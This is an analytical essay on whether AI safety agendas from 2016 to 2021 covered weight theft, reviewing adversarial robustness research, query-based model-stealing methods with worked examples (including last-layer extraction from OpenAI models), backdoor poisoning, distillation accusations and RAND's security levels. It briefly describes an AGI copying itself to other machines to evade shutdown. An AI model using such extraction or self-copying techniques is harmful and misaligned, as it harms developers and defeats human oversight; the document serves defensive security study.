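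Everitt and colleagues compared the problems in nine research programmes, three of which they had to infer from an institution's recent papers. "Security" or "secure" appears in only two of the nine lists, those of the Future of Life Institute and a Berkeley group, and both used the word to cover more than hostile inputs. DeepMind's list includes "adversaries". The list for Amodei and colleagues' agenda contains none of these words, because Everitt and colleagues included its five accident problems but not the related problems at the end of the agenda.

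From these lists they drew seven groups of problems. One is security, for which they ask, "How to design AGIs that are robust to adversaries and adversarial environments?" They split the answer into two parts: agents that are robust to adversarial inputs, and "sandboxed AGI protected from adversaries". A sandbox normally keeps a program from affecting the rest of the computer, but here it keeps attackers from reaching the program. They took this idea from the Berkeley group, whose list includes secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that other software on the same machine can't read.

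That second part could have covered weight theft, since a model inside a working enclave is hard to copy, but it is missing from the discussion of solutions a few pages later. There, Everitt and colleagues reused most of the same headings, and under "Security" they discussed only adversarial examples, which they called "adversarial counterexamples". Of the two short paragraphs in that discussion, one says that small changes to an input can cause severe errors, and the other describes Reluplex, an algorithm that Katz and colleagues had published in 2017.

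Reluplex is a verification method for networks made of rectified linear units, a common building block that passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each unit is in effect either on or off. Once all of these states are fixed, the network is linear, and a standard technique called the simplex algorithm can determine whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. The difficulty is the number of combinations. A network with 300 units has

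2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰

possible patterns of on and off, far too many to check one by one. Reluplex puts off splitting the problem into cases until it has to, and Katz and colleagues used it to verify networks with 300 units in eight layers. Everitt and colleagues called this a breakthrough. It probably was one, although the networks were tiny even by the standards of 2018.

Elsewhere, the review comes close to discussing weight theft. Under "boxing", which means restricting what an AGI can do to the outside world, Everitt and colleagues mentioned homomorphic encryption, a way to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If developers encrypt a neural network this way, its predictions are encrypted too, and a human operator with the key decides which of them to read. A thief who copied the network without the key couldn't read its predictions, but the review presents the encryption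 only as a way to contain the AGI.

In their review, Everitt and colleagues worried that an AGI might create "subagents", for example by running copies of its own code on other machines, so that shutting down the original would no longer be enough. They compared the spread of these copies to a disease. A human who stole the code could also leave the developer with copies it couldn't shut down, but the review discusses copying by the AGI itself.

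They also borrowed the phrase "security mindset" from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, using it to mean guarding against anything that isn't guaranteed to go right, as well as things that can clearly go wrong. They added that the biggest safety problem might be one nobody had thought of yet.

### Attackers under every heading

John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the first agenda in 2016, also helped to write *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which they called a revised and expanded list. It divides the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment (building models that pursue human values) and a fourth area about the conditions in which people use AI systems. Attackers are much more prominent than in 2016 and appear under all four headings.

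Hendrycks and colleagues put adversarial inputs under robustness, next to "black swans", rare events such as a stock market crash. They thought researchers had become too attached to one simplified version of the problem, in which the attacker may alter an input only by a small, precisely measured amount. A malware author has no such limit, since the program only has to get past the detector and doesn't need to look almost identical to a harmless one. Someone who wants to get a picture past a copyright filter can rotate it.

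They also noted that the white-box setting is not always realistic. They suggested that a company that lets outsiders only query its model may be able to defend it against attackers who can make few or no queries. That defence depends on keeping the weights secret, but the passage doesn't cover how to do that.

Under alignment, the adversary may be another program. A developer might train one network to judge how well an agent's behaviour matches human wishes, then train the agent to maximise its score. The agent will tend to find behaviour that the judge overrates, much as an attacker finds images that a classifier gets wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore wanted the judging network to be adversarially robust. Adversarial examples are thus worth studying even without a human attacker, which helps explain why a paper about safety would give them so much space.

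Backdoors appear under monitoring, in a part about hidden functions. The example is a building's face recognition system that lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. An attacker can plant such a backdoor by posting a few poisoned images, code snippets or sentences on a public website. Because many developers build on the same few ready-made models, one compromised model can pass its backdoor on to many others.

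The attacker can also write a backdoor directly into a model's weights. He needs to be able to change the weight files, so he may be an employee, a supplier or an intruder. Hendrycks and colleagues asked for research on detecting and removing backdoors after he has succeeded, and for contests between researchers who play attackers and auditors. Their description of the problem does not cover how he got to the files or how a company could have stopped him.

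### The sentence about secure computers

Ordinary computer security appears in the fourth area, under the heading "ML for Cybersecurity". Hendrycks and colleagues first wrote that attackers could take control of AI systems by exploiting flaws in the traditional software those systems work with. In the next sentence, which is the closest these agendas come to discussing weight theft, they wrote that some systems may be "private or unsuitable for proliferation", and will therefore need to run "on computers that are secure".

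"Unsuitable for proliferation" sounds like a description of weapons, and it implies that some models would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Keeping the files away from other people is then a matter of safety as well as business. The sentence doesn't mention weights or thieves, but preventing theft of the weights seems to be the only plausible purpose of the secure computers.

The sentence may not have been in the paper's first release in 2021. It comes from a revised version, in which the fourth area is "External Safety" in the abstract and "Systemic Safety" in the body.

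Nothing in the rest of the section develops the idea. The authors went on to a separate worry, that AI might make cyberattacks cheaper, faster and easier for unskilled people to carry out, perhaps to the point where attackers gain a lasting advantage over defenders. For that reason they recommended research on techniques that are clearly defensive. All of their suggestions apply machine learning to the defence of computers in general:

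- detecting intruders and people who impersonate legitimate users
- finding flaws in code, and generating unexpected inputs that make programs fail
- recognising malicious code that its authors have disguised
- noticing when a program sends data over the network that it shouldn't
- predicting the next stage of an attack
- writing security patches automatically

Some of these would help a company protect its weights. For example, a monitor that notices unusual network traffic might catch a thief transferring the files out. But the section contains no proposals about who should have access to weights, how many copies a company should keep, or how to check employees and suppliers. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that their list was incomplete and that they had concentrated on machine-learning research because they expected most of their readers to be researchers in that field.

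Hendrycks and colleagues returned briefly to the threat in their conclusion, warning that even a system with good aims can fail because someone feeds it hostile inputs or tampers with the software underneath it. This puts adversarial attacks and intrusion side by side as two ways for the same system to fail, a pairing that would have looked odd in the 2016 agenda.

### Did the agendas define security as robustness?

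Only the survey by Everitt and colleagues treated adversarial robustness as security. Amodei and colleagues kept "security" and "robustness" separate. The DeepMind researchers put adversaries under robustness and had no "security" category. Hendrycks and colleagues also put adversaries under robustness, but used "cybersecurity" in its usual sense. The documents cover a similar, narrow range of attacks, mostly on inputs and training data, but they don't share a definition of "security".

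The six documents are also not fully independent. Everitt worked on both the gridworlds and the survey, Schulman and Steinhardt worked on both the first agenda and the last, and three of the documents come from DeepMind. Not all six are agendas in the strict sense, since one is a set of test environments, one a literature review and one a blog post about a single line of research. Agreement among them is better evidence of what a fairly small circle of researchers thought than of what the whole field thought.

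| Document | Authors' institutions | Where "security" appears | What the authors filed there, or where they put attackers instead | Theft or intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford, Berkeley | Introduction; list of related problems; a footnote | Hostile inputs and corrupted data, outside the five main problems | Not in the security entry or its six references |
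| Leike and colleagues, 2017 | DeepMind, Australian National University | Not a category | Adversaries, under robustness | Not among the eight problems; an agent can damage its own program |
| Ortega and Maini, 2018, quoted by Vika | DeepMind | Not one of the three areas | No area of its own for attackers | Not one of the three areas |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2018 | Australian National University | Problem list; heading of a section on solutions | Robustness to adversaries; the solutions cover only adversarial examples | Sandboxing against adversaries, in the problem list only |
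| DeepMind, 2019 | DeepMind | Not in its account of the problem | Adversarial inputs, as bugs | Not in its account of the problem |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Berkeley, Google, OpenAI | Section on machine learning for cybersecurity | Machine learning for computer defence; adversaries are under robustness, backdoors under monitoring | Yes: one sentence on secure computers, and two mentions of attacks through ordinary software |

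## Why could robustness research proceed without asking who holds the weights?

The agendas directed readers to research on adversarial robustness, which had a standard experiment. A researcher trains a model, attacks it with altered inputs and counts how many it still classifies correctly. The attacker usually knows the weights from the start, so the researcher doesn't have to explain how the attacker obtained them.

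### Training against the worst case

In ordinary training, a program looks for weights that make the model's average error as small as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let an attacker alter each training example first. Their objective is to

minimise, over w, the average over examples (x, y) of: max J(w, x + δ, y), with δ in S

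where J again measures how wrong the model's answer is when the right label is y. The attacker adds a change δ to the input x, and S is the set of changes she may choose from. For images, S usually lets her move every pixel by at most ε. She looks for the change that does the most damage, and the defender looks for weights that keep even that damage small.

Suppose the defender can choose between two sets of weights, and the attacker can leave an image alone, make change 1 or make change 2. The errors in those three cases are 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0 with the first set of weights, and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 with the second. Ordinary training selects the first set because its error on the unchanged image is lower, while robust training selects the second because its largest error is 0.7 instead of 3.0.

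The attacker chooses after the defender and can see the weights. If she had to choose without seeing them, she might pick change 1, which does little harm to either set.

Mądry and colleagues found δ by repeating the fast gradient sign method in small steps and limiting each pixel's total change to ε. This method needs the model's weights, which are readily available during training because the attack is a few lines of code in the defender's own program.

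Mądry and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of things like frogs and lorries, and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Their network classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0 per cent under a seven-step attack and 45.8 per cent under a twenty-step one. With ordinary training, the network could reach 95.2 per cent on unaltered pictures, so training for robustness reduced its accuracy on them.

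"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" states that its methods specify "a concrete security guarantee that would protect against any adversary". In the paper's formula, an adversary is someone who adds a perturbation δ from an allowed set S to an input, so someone who copies the model's weights doesn't count as an adversary.

### Sixty per cent before and after a theft

Suppose a company tests an image classifier on 10,000 pictures. The testers use the weights to design the most damaging changes they can find to each picture, within a set limit, and the model still classifies 6,000 correctly, a score of 60 per cent. That night an intruder copies the weight files. In the morning the testers repeat the test on the same pictures with the same limit. Copying the files did not change the company's weights, so the score is still 60 per cent.

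The score depends on the weights, the pictures, the allowed changes and how well the testers search, not on how many people have a copy of the model. It would still be 60 per cent if the intruder posted the files on a public website, or if the company had spent the previous year securing its servers. A researcher who wanted a better score therefore had no reason to work on access controls.

A black-box test can measure part of the robustness lost when an attacker obtains the weights. Mądry and colleagues also attacked their network with pictures designed on a separately trained copy, as an attacker without the real weights might. The seven-step attack then left 64.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 50.0 per cent when the attacker had the real weights. On handwritten digits, the most effective attacks left 95.4 per cent without the weights and 89.3 per cent with them. Stealing the weights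 would therefore have let an attacker reduce accuracy by about 14 more percentage points on the pictures and 6 more on the digits.

The same team also ran a public contest in which the weights were secret at first. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, published the training code and architecture of a digit classifier but withheld its weights. They also published a digital fingerprint of the weight file so that anyone could later check that the released model was the same one. Contestants submitted altered digits, and the best entry reduced the model's accuracy to 92.76 per cent. The organisers released the weights in October 2017, as planned. Within weeks, a standard attack that used them lowered accuracy to 89.62 per cent, and by August 2021 the best attack had lowered it to 88.00 per cent.

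The number of errors on 10,000 digits rose from 724 to 1,038 soon after the release and eventually to 1,200. The later increase presumably came more from better attack methods than from the release. Secrecy gave this model some protection, but not much, because contestants could train similar models themselves.

These figures measure only how a theft affects robustness. The thief mainly gains a working model, whether it scores 60 or 100 per cent.

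### Why researchers gave the attacker the weights

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences that Goodfellow, Papernot and Mądry co-wrote, gives several good reasons for the white-box norm. One is Kerckhoffs's principle, from an 1883 work on cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Designs leak, and outsiders can reconstruct them, so a defender who relies on a secret design may be vulnerable without knowing it.

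A white-box test also covers weaker attackers. Someone who knows the weights can ignore them and do whatever an outsider would do, so a model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every attack by an outsider, but not necessarily the reverse.

A white-box attacker can read the whole model but can't change it, and she uses what she reads only to design inputs. Carlini and colleagues noted that an attacker without any limits could flip bits in the weights or plant a backdoor. They put such attacks outside the scope of defences against adversarial examples, because no defence would be meaningful without some limits on the attacker.

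Researchers had another reason to be strict, because many defences turned out to work only against the attacks their designers had tried. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to have white-box robustness, but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the harmful inputs. The paper's attacks bypassed six of the seven completely and one partly.

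One of the six, from a team that included Goodfellow, replaced the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row as it was, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. The team combined this with adversarial training (training on attacked examples, as Mądry and colleagues did) and reported 80 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

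Athalye and colleagues replaced the abrupt steps with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30 per cent. Adversarial training alone gave about 50 per cent, so the addition had made the model less robust.

In the designers' own tests, images built to fool a different network lowered accuracy to 67 per cent, further than the white-box attack, which used the weights, had lowered it. Extra knowledge can't make the best possible attack weaker, so the white-box attack must have been a poor one. Researchers could only make this check by giving an attacker the weights and comparing the results.

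Two of the nine defences held up, and both were forms of adversarial training. Better testing didn't solve the problem. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen more published defences, even though their designers had tried to test them with tailored attacks.

Robustness has improved slowly since then. In 2026, *Adversarial Robustness*, a CodeSOTA web page that collects benchmark results, listed a top score of 71.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 with the same limit on changes that Mądry and colleagues had used. The model with that score still misclassifies nearly three in ten of these very small pictures under attack. The score is about 25 points above the 45.8 per cent of 2017, and the true gain is probably larger because the newer test uses stronger attacks. Higher scores may well exist, since the page lists only three models and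 the top one dates from 2023.

Robustness is no easier to guarantee for language models, because their users can type almost anything and there is no natural equivalent of a small ε. NIST's 2025 terminology still described defences in general as mostly empirical. Progress on robustness does not show how well a company guards its files.

### A cipher has a key

The comparison with cryptography fails because a white-box test usually involves nothing comparable to a secret key. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, which somebody has to guard. In a white-box test, the attacker is assumed to know the model's weights as well as its design.

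Weights do badly on both of the tests that Carlini and colleagues set for a secret, or key, that a defence may rely on. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about it.

To replace the weights, the company would have to train the model again, which costs tens of millions of dollars or more for the largest models. The old weights would also still be useful to an attacker. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, pictures designed on a separately trained copy lowered accuracy from 87.3 to 64.2 per cent, which is over 60 per cent of the drop caused by pictures designed on the real weights. An attacker with the old weights would be in much the same position as that experimenter. On the second test, every answer from a model reveals something about its weights, and with enough answers attackers can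 imitate the model.

Randomness is a partial exception. Carlini and colleagues allowed a defence to keep its random numbers secret if it draws new ones for every query and the attacker knows how it draws them. These numbers are easy to replace and soon go out of date. But they only make a single answer harder to manipulate, and someone who steals the model can run a copy and draw her own numbers.

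Researchers were right not to make robustness depend on secret weights, but whether the weights are worth guarding for other reasons is a separate question. Weights are valuable in themselves, so a developer who assumes in testing that an attacker has them still has reason to guard them. Kerckhoffs's principle identifies the key as the thing a cipher's owner has to protect, whereas a white-box test produces a score without identifying what to keep safe.

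### Models that outsiders can only query

Athalye and colleagues listed the weights among the things a defender might keep secret. They thought a convincing threat model had to give the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries, but not necessarily the weights.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (Hendrycks et al.) suggests that a developer may be able to defend a query-only model against outsiders who can send few queries or none. Without the weights, these attackers can't calculate the model's gradients, and those who can't send queries have to prepare their inputs on other models.

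This makes robustness depend on keeping the weights secret. Suppose the company in the earlier example finds that its model classifies 75 per cent of pictures correctly when attacked by outsiders with a small number of queries, and 60 per cent when attacked by someone who has the weights. The company can honestly advertise 75 per cent only while the weights remain secret. If they are stolen, the figure is wrong even though the model is unchanged.

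Hendrycks and colleagues next list cars that compare pictures from several cameras, defences that adapt while in use, more and better training data, new architectures, improved adversarial training, and mathematical certificates of robustness. All of these change the model, its data or its inputs, and none concerns keeping the weights secure. Their sentence about secure computers comes much later, under cybersecurity.

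The suggestion is a short aside in a list of research directions, and a reader could easily infer the missing step. But a reader who used the list to decide what needed doing would have found plenty of work on robustness but none on the secrecy that this kind of robustness depends on.

### How realistic was the attacker?

A sharp criticism of these experiments came from inside Google Brain. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed more than fifty papers on defences and found that all of them set nearly the same rules for the attacker. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input, may change it by at most ε, and wins if the model gets it wrong. Many of the papers called this a security problem, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real situation in which an attacker would have to follow these rules.

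Gilmer and colleagues found several situations in which people had good reason to fool a classifier. Someone streaming a boxing match illegally wants to get it past a copyright filter, and the viewers will put up with odd cropping. A harasser wants to get intimate pictures of another person past a social network's filter. Spammers and malware authors have been evading filters for decades. A thief may want to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face. None of these people needs to make a change too small to see, and the researchers couldn't find a convincing case of anyone who did.

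They then went through five examples that the papers themselves had used:

| Example | What the attacker wants | Why the small-change game fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | To make self-driving cars crash | She can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, and cars must cope with missing signs anyway |
| Malware | To get a malicious program past a detector | She can rewrite the program in any way that keeps it working |
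| Face recognition | To enter a restricted area as someone else | A good disguise would fool the guards as well as the camera |
| Licence plate | To avoid traffic fines | People may review the photographs, so she would rather hide the plate from them too |
| Cheque | To get more money than the cheque says | A bank clerk who looks at the image will see the mismatch |

Some defences made matters worse for a company facing unsophisticated attackers. Many increased the model's errors on ordinary inputs, which anyone can find by trying enough of those inputs. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which was then the best under the standard rules. They drew a randomly placed line across each digit, which left it readable, and typically needed only six tries to cause a mistake. The attack used neither the weights nor the training data.

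They also doubted the white-box assumption. A social network might ban the harasser after a single forbidden upload, so it could be reasonable to assume that he gets only a few queries and knows little about the model. In all of their scenarios the attacker tries to get something past a classifier or make it do something wrong, and none of them involves breaking into the company that built it.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" equates an attacker's success with causing a labelling error, so it could leave aside the question of who holds the weights. It does caution that if an attacker could reach her goal more easily without such an error, games built on this definition might be missing something important about the system's security. Its example is a fallen stop sign. I think weight theft is a much better example, because the thief gets what she wants while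 the model labels everything correctly.

Goodfellow, who co-wrote the critical paper by Gilmer and colleagues, was among those who defended the simplified problem. In views he added to the paper, he argued that work on small changes could be useful basic research with later security benefits, and that the number of a model's errors usually mattered less to security than how easily an attacker could find and repeat them. According to the paper, he, Shlens and Szegedy had meant the small-change game as a toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones. This had not happened by 2018. The best solutions worked for the kind of change that researchers had trained against but did not seem to help with others.

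Carlini and colleagues conceded in 2019 that the game was "highly limited" and didn't match real threats perfectly. They defended it by arguing that a model which fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too. This is true for an attacker with the same knowledge, because allowing additional changes can't make the worst one less harmful. Robustness to small changes is therefore necessary, though far from sufficient, for robustness to larger sets that include them. The argument is weaker for an attacker who doesn't know the weights, because she may never find the tiny change that defeats the model.

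They also gave two reasons unrelated to crime for studying attacks. One was to compare machines with people, who cope far better with altered pictures. The other was to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the failure, whereas an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly. The tester should have the weights for this work because they help her search. She works for the developer, or at least with its permission, so the research doesn't need to explain how she got them.

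## Did research on model stealing cover the theft of weights?

In most robustness tests, the attacker has the weights from the start. Other machine-learning researchers studied "model stealing", in which the attacker lacks the weights and wants them. They nearly always assumed that the attacker only sends queries, as any customer could, and reconstructs the model from the answers. They generally did not study attackers who break into the owner's computers.

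*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) examined the online services on which Amazon, Google and others let people train and query models. Customers of these services often pay for each answer and aren't supposed to get the model itself. The paper showed that they could often get it with little effort.

### Recovering three numbers with three queries

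The easiest target is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. With d inputs,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β))

where β is a constant. The same formula can be rearranged as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β

The attacker chooses the x values and the service returns p, which leaves only the d weights and β unknown. Each query gives one linear equation in these unknowns, so d + 1 independent queries are enough to find them.

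Suppose a bank's model estimates the chance that a customer will repay a loan from two inputs, income (x₁) and debt (x₂), on some fixed scale. The bank keeps the weights secret. They are w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, with β = 0.5. The attacker sends three queries:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What she learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + β = 2.5 |
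| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + β = −0.5 |

She subtracts β and gets w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. She can now work out the bank's answer for any customer without asking. For (1, 1) the total is 1.5, which gives a probability of about 82 per cent. This works only if her three queries don't lie on one straight line, because otherwise the third equation would follow from the first two.

The attack is less accurate when the bank's answers are less precise. If the bank rounds its probabilities to two decimals, she gets 1.95, −0.98 and 0.49, which are still close. If it answers only "yes" or "no", she learns from each query only whether the total is above or below some threshold. Tramèr and colleagues also tested this harder case. For several types of model, their copies matched the originals on more than 99 per cent of possible inputs, but some of these attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

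The team tested its methods on real services by attacking models it had trained in its own accounts. On Amazon's service, it copied one logistic regression with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries in about two and a half minutes. On BigML, a smaller service, it copied two decision trees with 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies matched the originals on every input tested. At Google's minimum price at the time, 50 cents per thousand queries, the 4,013-query attack, the largest of the four, would have cost about two dollars.

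Tramèr and colleagues gave three reasons why someone might steal a model: to use it without paying for each query, to learn about the private data it was trained on, and to find ways past a spam or fraud filter. The first is theft in the ordinary sense, though the loss is commercial.

### Neural networks

A neural network is harder to copy, and an attacker has to decide what counts as a good copy. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski and colleagues, 2019) separated accuracy, how often the copy is right, from fidelity, how often it agrees with the original. Suppose a model and its copy each get nine of ten pictures right but err on different ones. Both are 90 per cent accurate, but they disagree on two pictures, so the copy's fidelity is 80 per cent. A thief who wants a working product mainly cares about accuracy, while an attacker who wants to practise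 on the copy before attacking the original needs fidelity.

The simplest way to copy a network is to train a new one on its answers. Jagielski and colleagues did this to a model with several million weights that had learned from a billion images, and reduced the error rate of the attacker's own model by 10 per cent. But they found that a copy made this way can't match the original exactly. Training involves randomness, and even tiny variations in a graphics chip's calculations lead to different weights. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the copy reached a fidelity of at most 93.4 per cent, even though the attacker had all the training data and settings.

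The other approach is to calculate the weights directly. This works on small networks of rectified linear units, which turn negative numbers into zero. Take a network with one input and one unit:

y = 3 · max(0, 2x − 4)

The output is zero up to x = 2 and then rises by 6 for each unit of x. An attacker compares outputs at neighbouring inputs and finds a slope of 0 near x = 1 and 6 near x = 3. She follows the sloping line back to zero and finds the bend at x = 2. This gives her y = 6 · max(0, x − 2), a copy with different weights but the same output for every input. A larger network has many bends, and the attacker has to find them and work out which unit and layer causes each one. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a network in this direct way, and their copy agreed with the original on every test sample.

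Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated model stealing as codebreaking. The attacker chooses inputs, looks at the outputs and tries to work out the weights, as a cryptanalyst tries to work out a cipher's secret key. Unlike ciphers, which are designed to resist this kind of attack, networks are designed mainly to be accurate.

Cryptographers have kept extending this work. At the CRYPTO conference in August 2026, Asselineau, Derbez, Fouque and Minaud presented attacks on networks with other kinds of units. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) deals with an attacker who doesn't know the network's architecture.

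### The last layer of a language model

These direct methods didn't work on commercial language models, which are far larger and contain components the attacks could not handle. These models also take words as input, and an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount to measure the slope of the output. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to recover only the last layer.

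A language model first turns a prompt into a list of h numbers. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix of weights, W, and so produces a score for each of the l words and pieces of words the model knows:

scores = W · g(prompt)

where g stands for all the earlier layers. The number of scores is much larger than h. In the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA model, for example, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000.

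Because every score comes from the same h numbers, the scores can't vary independently. Suppose h is 1, the model's vocabulary has three words, and the last layer's weights are 2, 1 and −1. If the earlier layers produce a 2, the scores are (4, 2, −2). If they produce a 3, the scores are (6, 3, −3). Each list is a multiple of the other, so the attacker can tell that h is 1. She also learns the ratio of the weights, 2 : 1 : −1, but not their absolute size.

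For a real model, she collects lists of scores until each new one is just a combination of those she already has. The number of independent lists is h, also called the model's width. On an openly available model with a width of 2,048, the pattern became clear after slightly more than 2,048 lists. Commercial services didn't show users the full lists, but some returned enough information to reconstruct them with many queries. The team attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission:

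| Model | Width recovered | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. For the last three models, the researchers estimated the cost of recovering the last layer but did not recover it, to protect the weights. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

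The last layer holds only a small share of a model's weights. In the smallest LLaMA, it has about 131 million (4,096 × 32,000) of some 7 billion, or roughly 2 per cent. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract weights beyond this layer and didn't expect to steal a whole commercial model. Later that year, *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) still described attacks on large language models as having taken isolated components.

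Carlini and colleagues also assumed that the service leaked nothing except its answers, so their attacker couldn't learn from how long an answer took. They cited an exception in earlier work by Wei and colleagues (2020), who found that an attacker sharing a server with the model could recover the sizes of its hidden layers. This is closer to lab compromise, but it reveals the sizes of the layers, not their weights.

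### What developers say about copying through outputs

When developers complained about copying in 2025 and 2026, they mostly meant distillation, which doesn't require recovering a model's weights. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of it in early 2025. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that on 12 February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese firms were using intermediaries to get round its access restrictions and had moved on to more elaborate methods.

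In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so a limit on each account would have had to be fairly low to make much difference. Google DeepMind also reported attempts to copy its models but didn't say who was behind them.

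US agencies made similar accusations in September. They wrote in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) that the distillation campaigns had been running since at least late 2024 and were the core of the companies' development strategy.

These are accusations by competitors and their government. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reported that China rejected them. Critics point out that American developers have also been accused of training on other people's work without permission. Distillation is also an ordinary technique that developers use on their own models.

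In Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that China was "in effect, stealing the weights of our best AI models". This is an overstatement if he meant that the Chinese companies have the weights. Distilling a model means training a new one with its own weights, which takes computers and staff and may produce a weaker model, whereas a thief who copies the weight files has the original immediately.

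Model stealing and weight theft still share some consequences. Anthropic argued that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals, so dangerous abilities could spread without those safeguards. This is also one of the main worries about stolen weights, and it is much more serious than a customer avoiding payment for a logistic regression.

### Theft in RAND's 2024 study

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* examines how someone might obtain the files containing a model's weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at leading AI companies, and lists 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine categories. The experts also estimated how likely different attackers were to succeed.

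The study ranks attackers by their resources and defines a security level for each rank:

| Security level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
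| 4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, and help from the state |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, and infrastructure built over decades |

Each level adds measures to those of the levels below it. A company needs two independent layers of defence at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. RAND thought in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

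Extraction and distillation are two of the 38 routes on the list, but the experts thought both were less likely to help an attacker than bribery and other forms of cooperation with employees. For a criminal group or an insider, they put the chance of helping at no more than 20 per cent for extraction, 20 to 40 per cent for distillation, and 60 to 80 per cent for bribery. For the most capable states, the figures were 40 to 60 per cent for both extraction and distillation, and over 80 per cent for bribery.

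These estimates are rough averages of expert opinion. They assume a typical technology company with only basic security, and an attempt counts as a success if it gets the attacker closer to the weights. The experts agreed that the figures for attacks specific to AI were especially uncertain, and RAND warned that extraction and distillation could change very quickly. If the accusations of 2026 are even partly right, distillation has become a bigger problem than the scores suggest.

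### Which of these routes did the agendas touch?

Hendrycks and colleagues' 2021 agenda is the only one with any real overlap with RAND's list:

| RAND's category | Number of routes | Closest match in the agendas of 2016 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Flaws in ordinary software, and tools to find and fix them (2021) |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Detecting people who impersonate legitimate users (2021) |
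| Undermining the access control system | 4 | None |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | None |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Tampered ready-made models, as a source of backdoors (2021) |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | None |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | None |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | None, apart from the tampered models above |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery or extortion | 5 | None |

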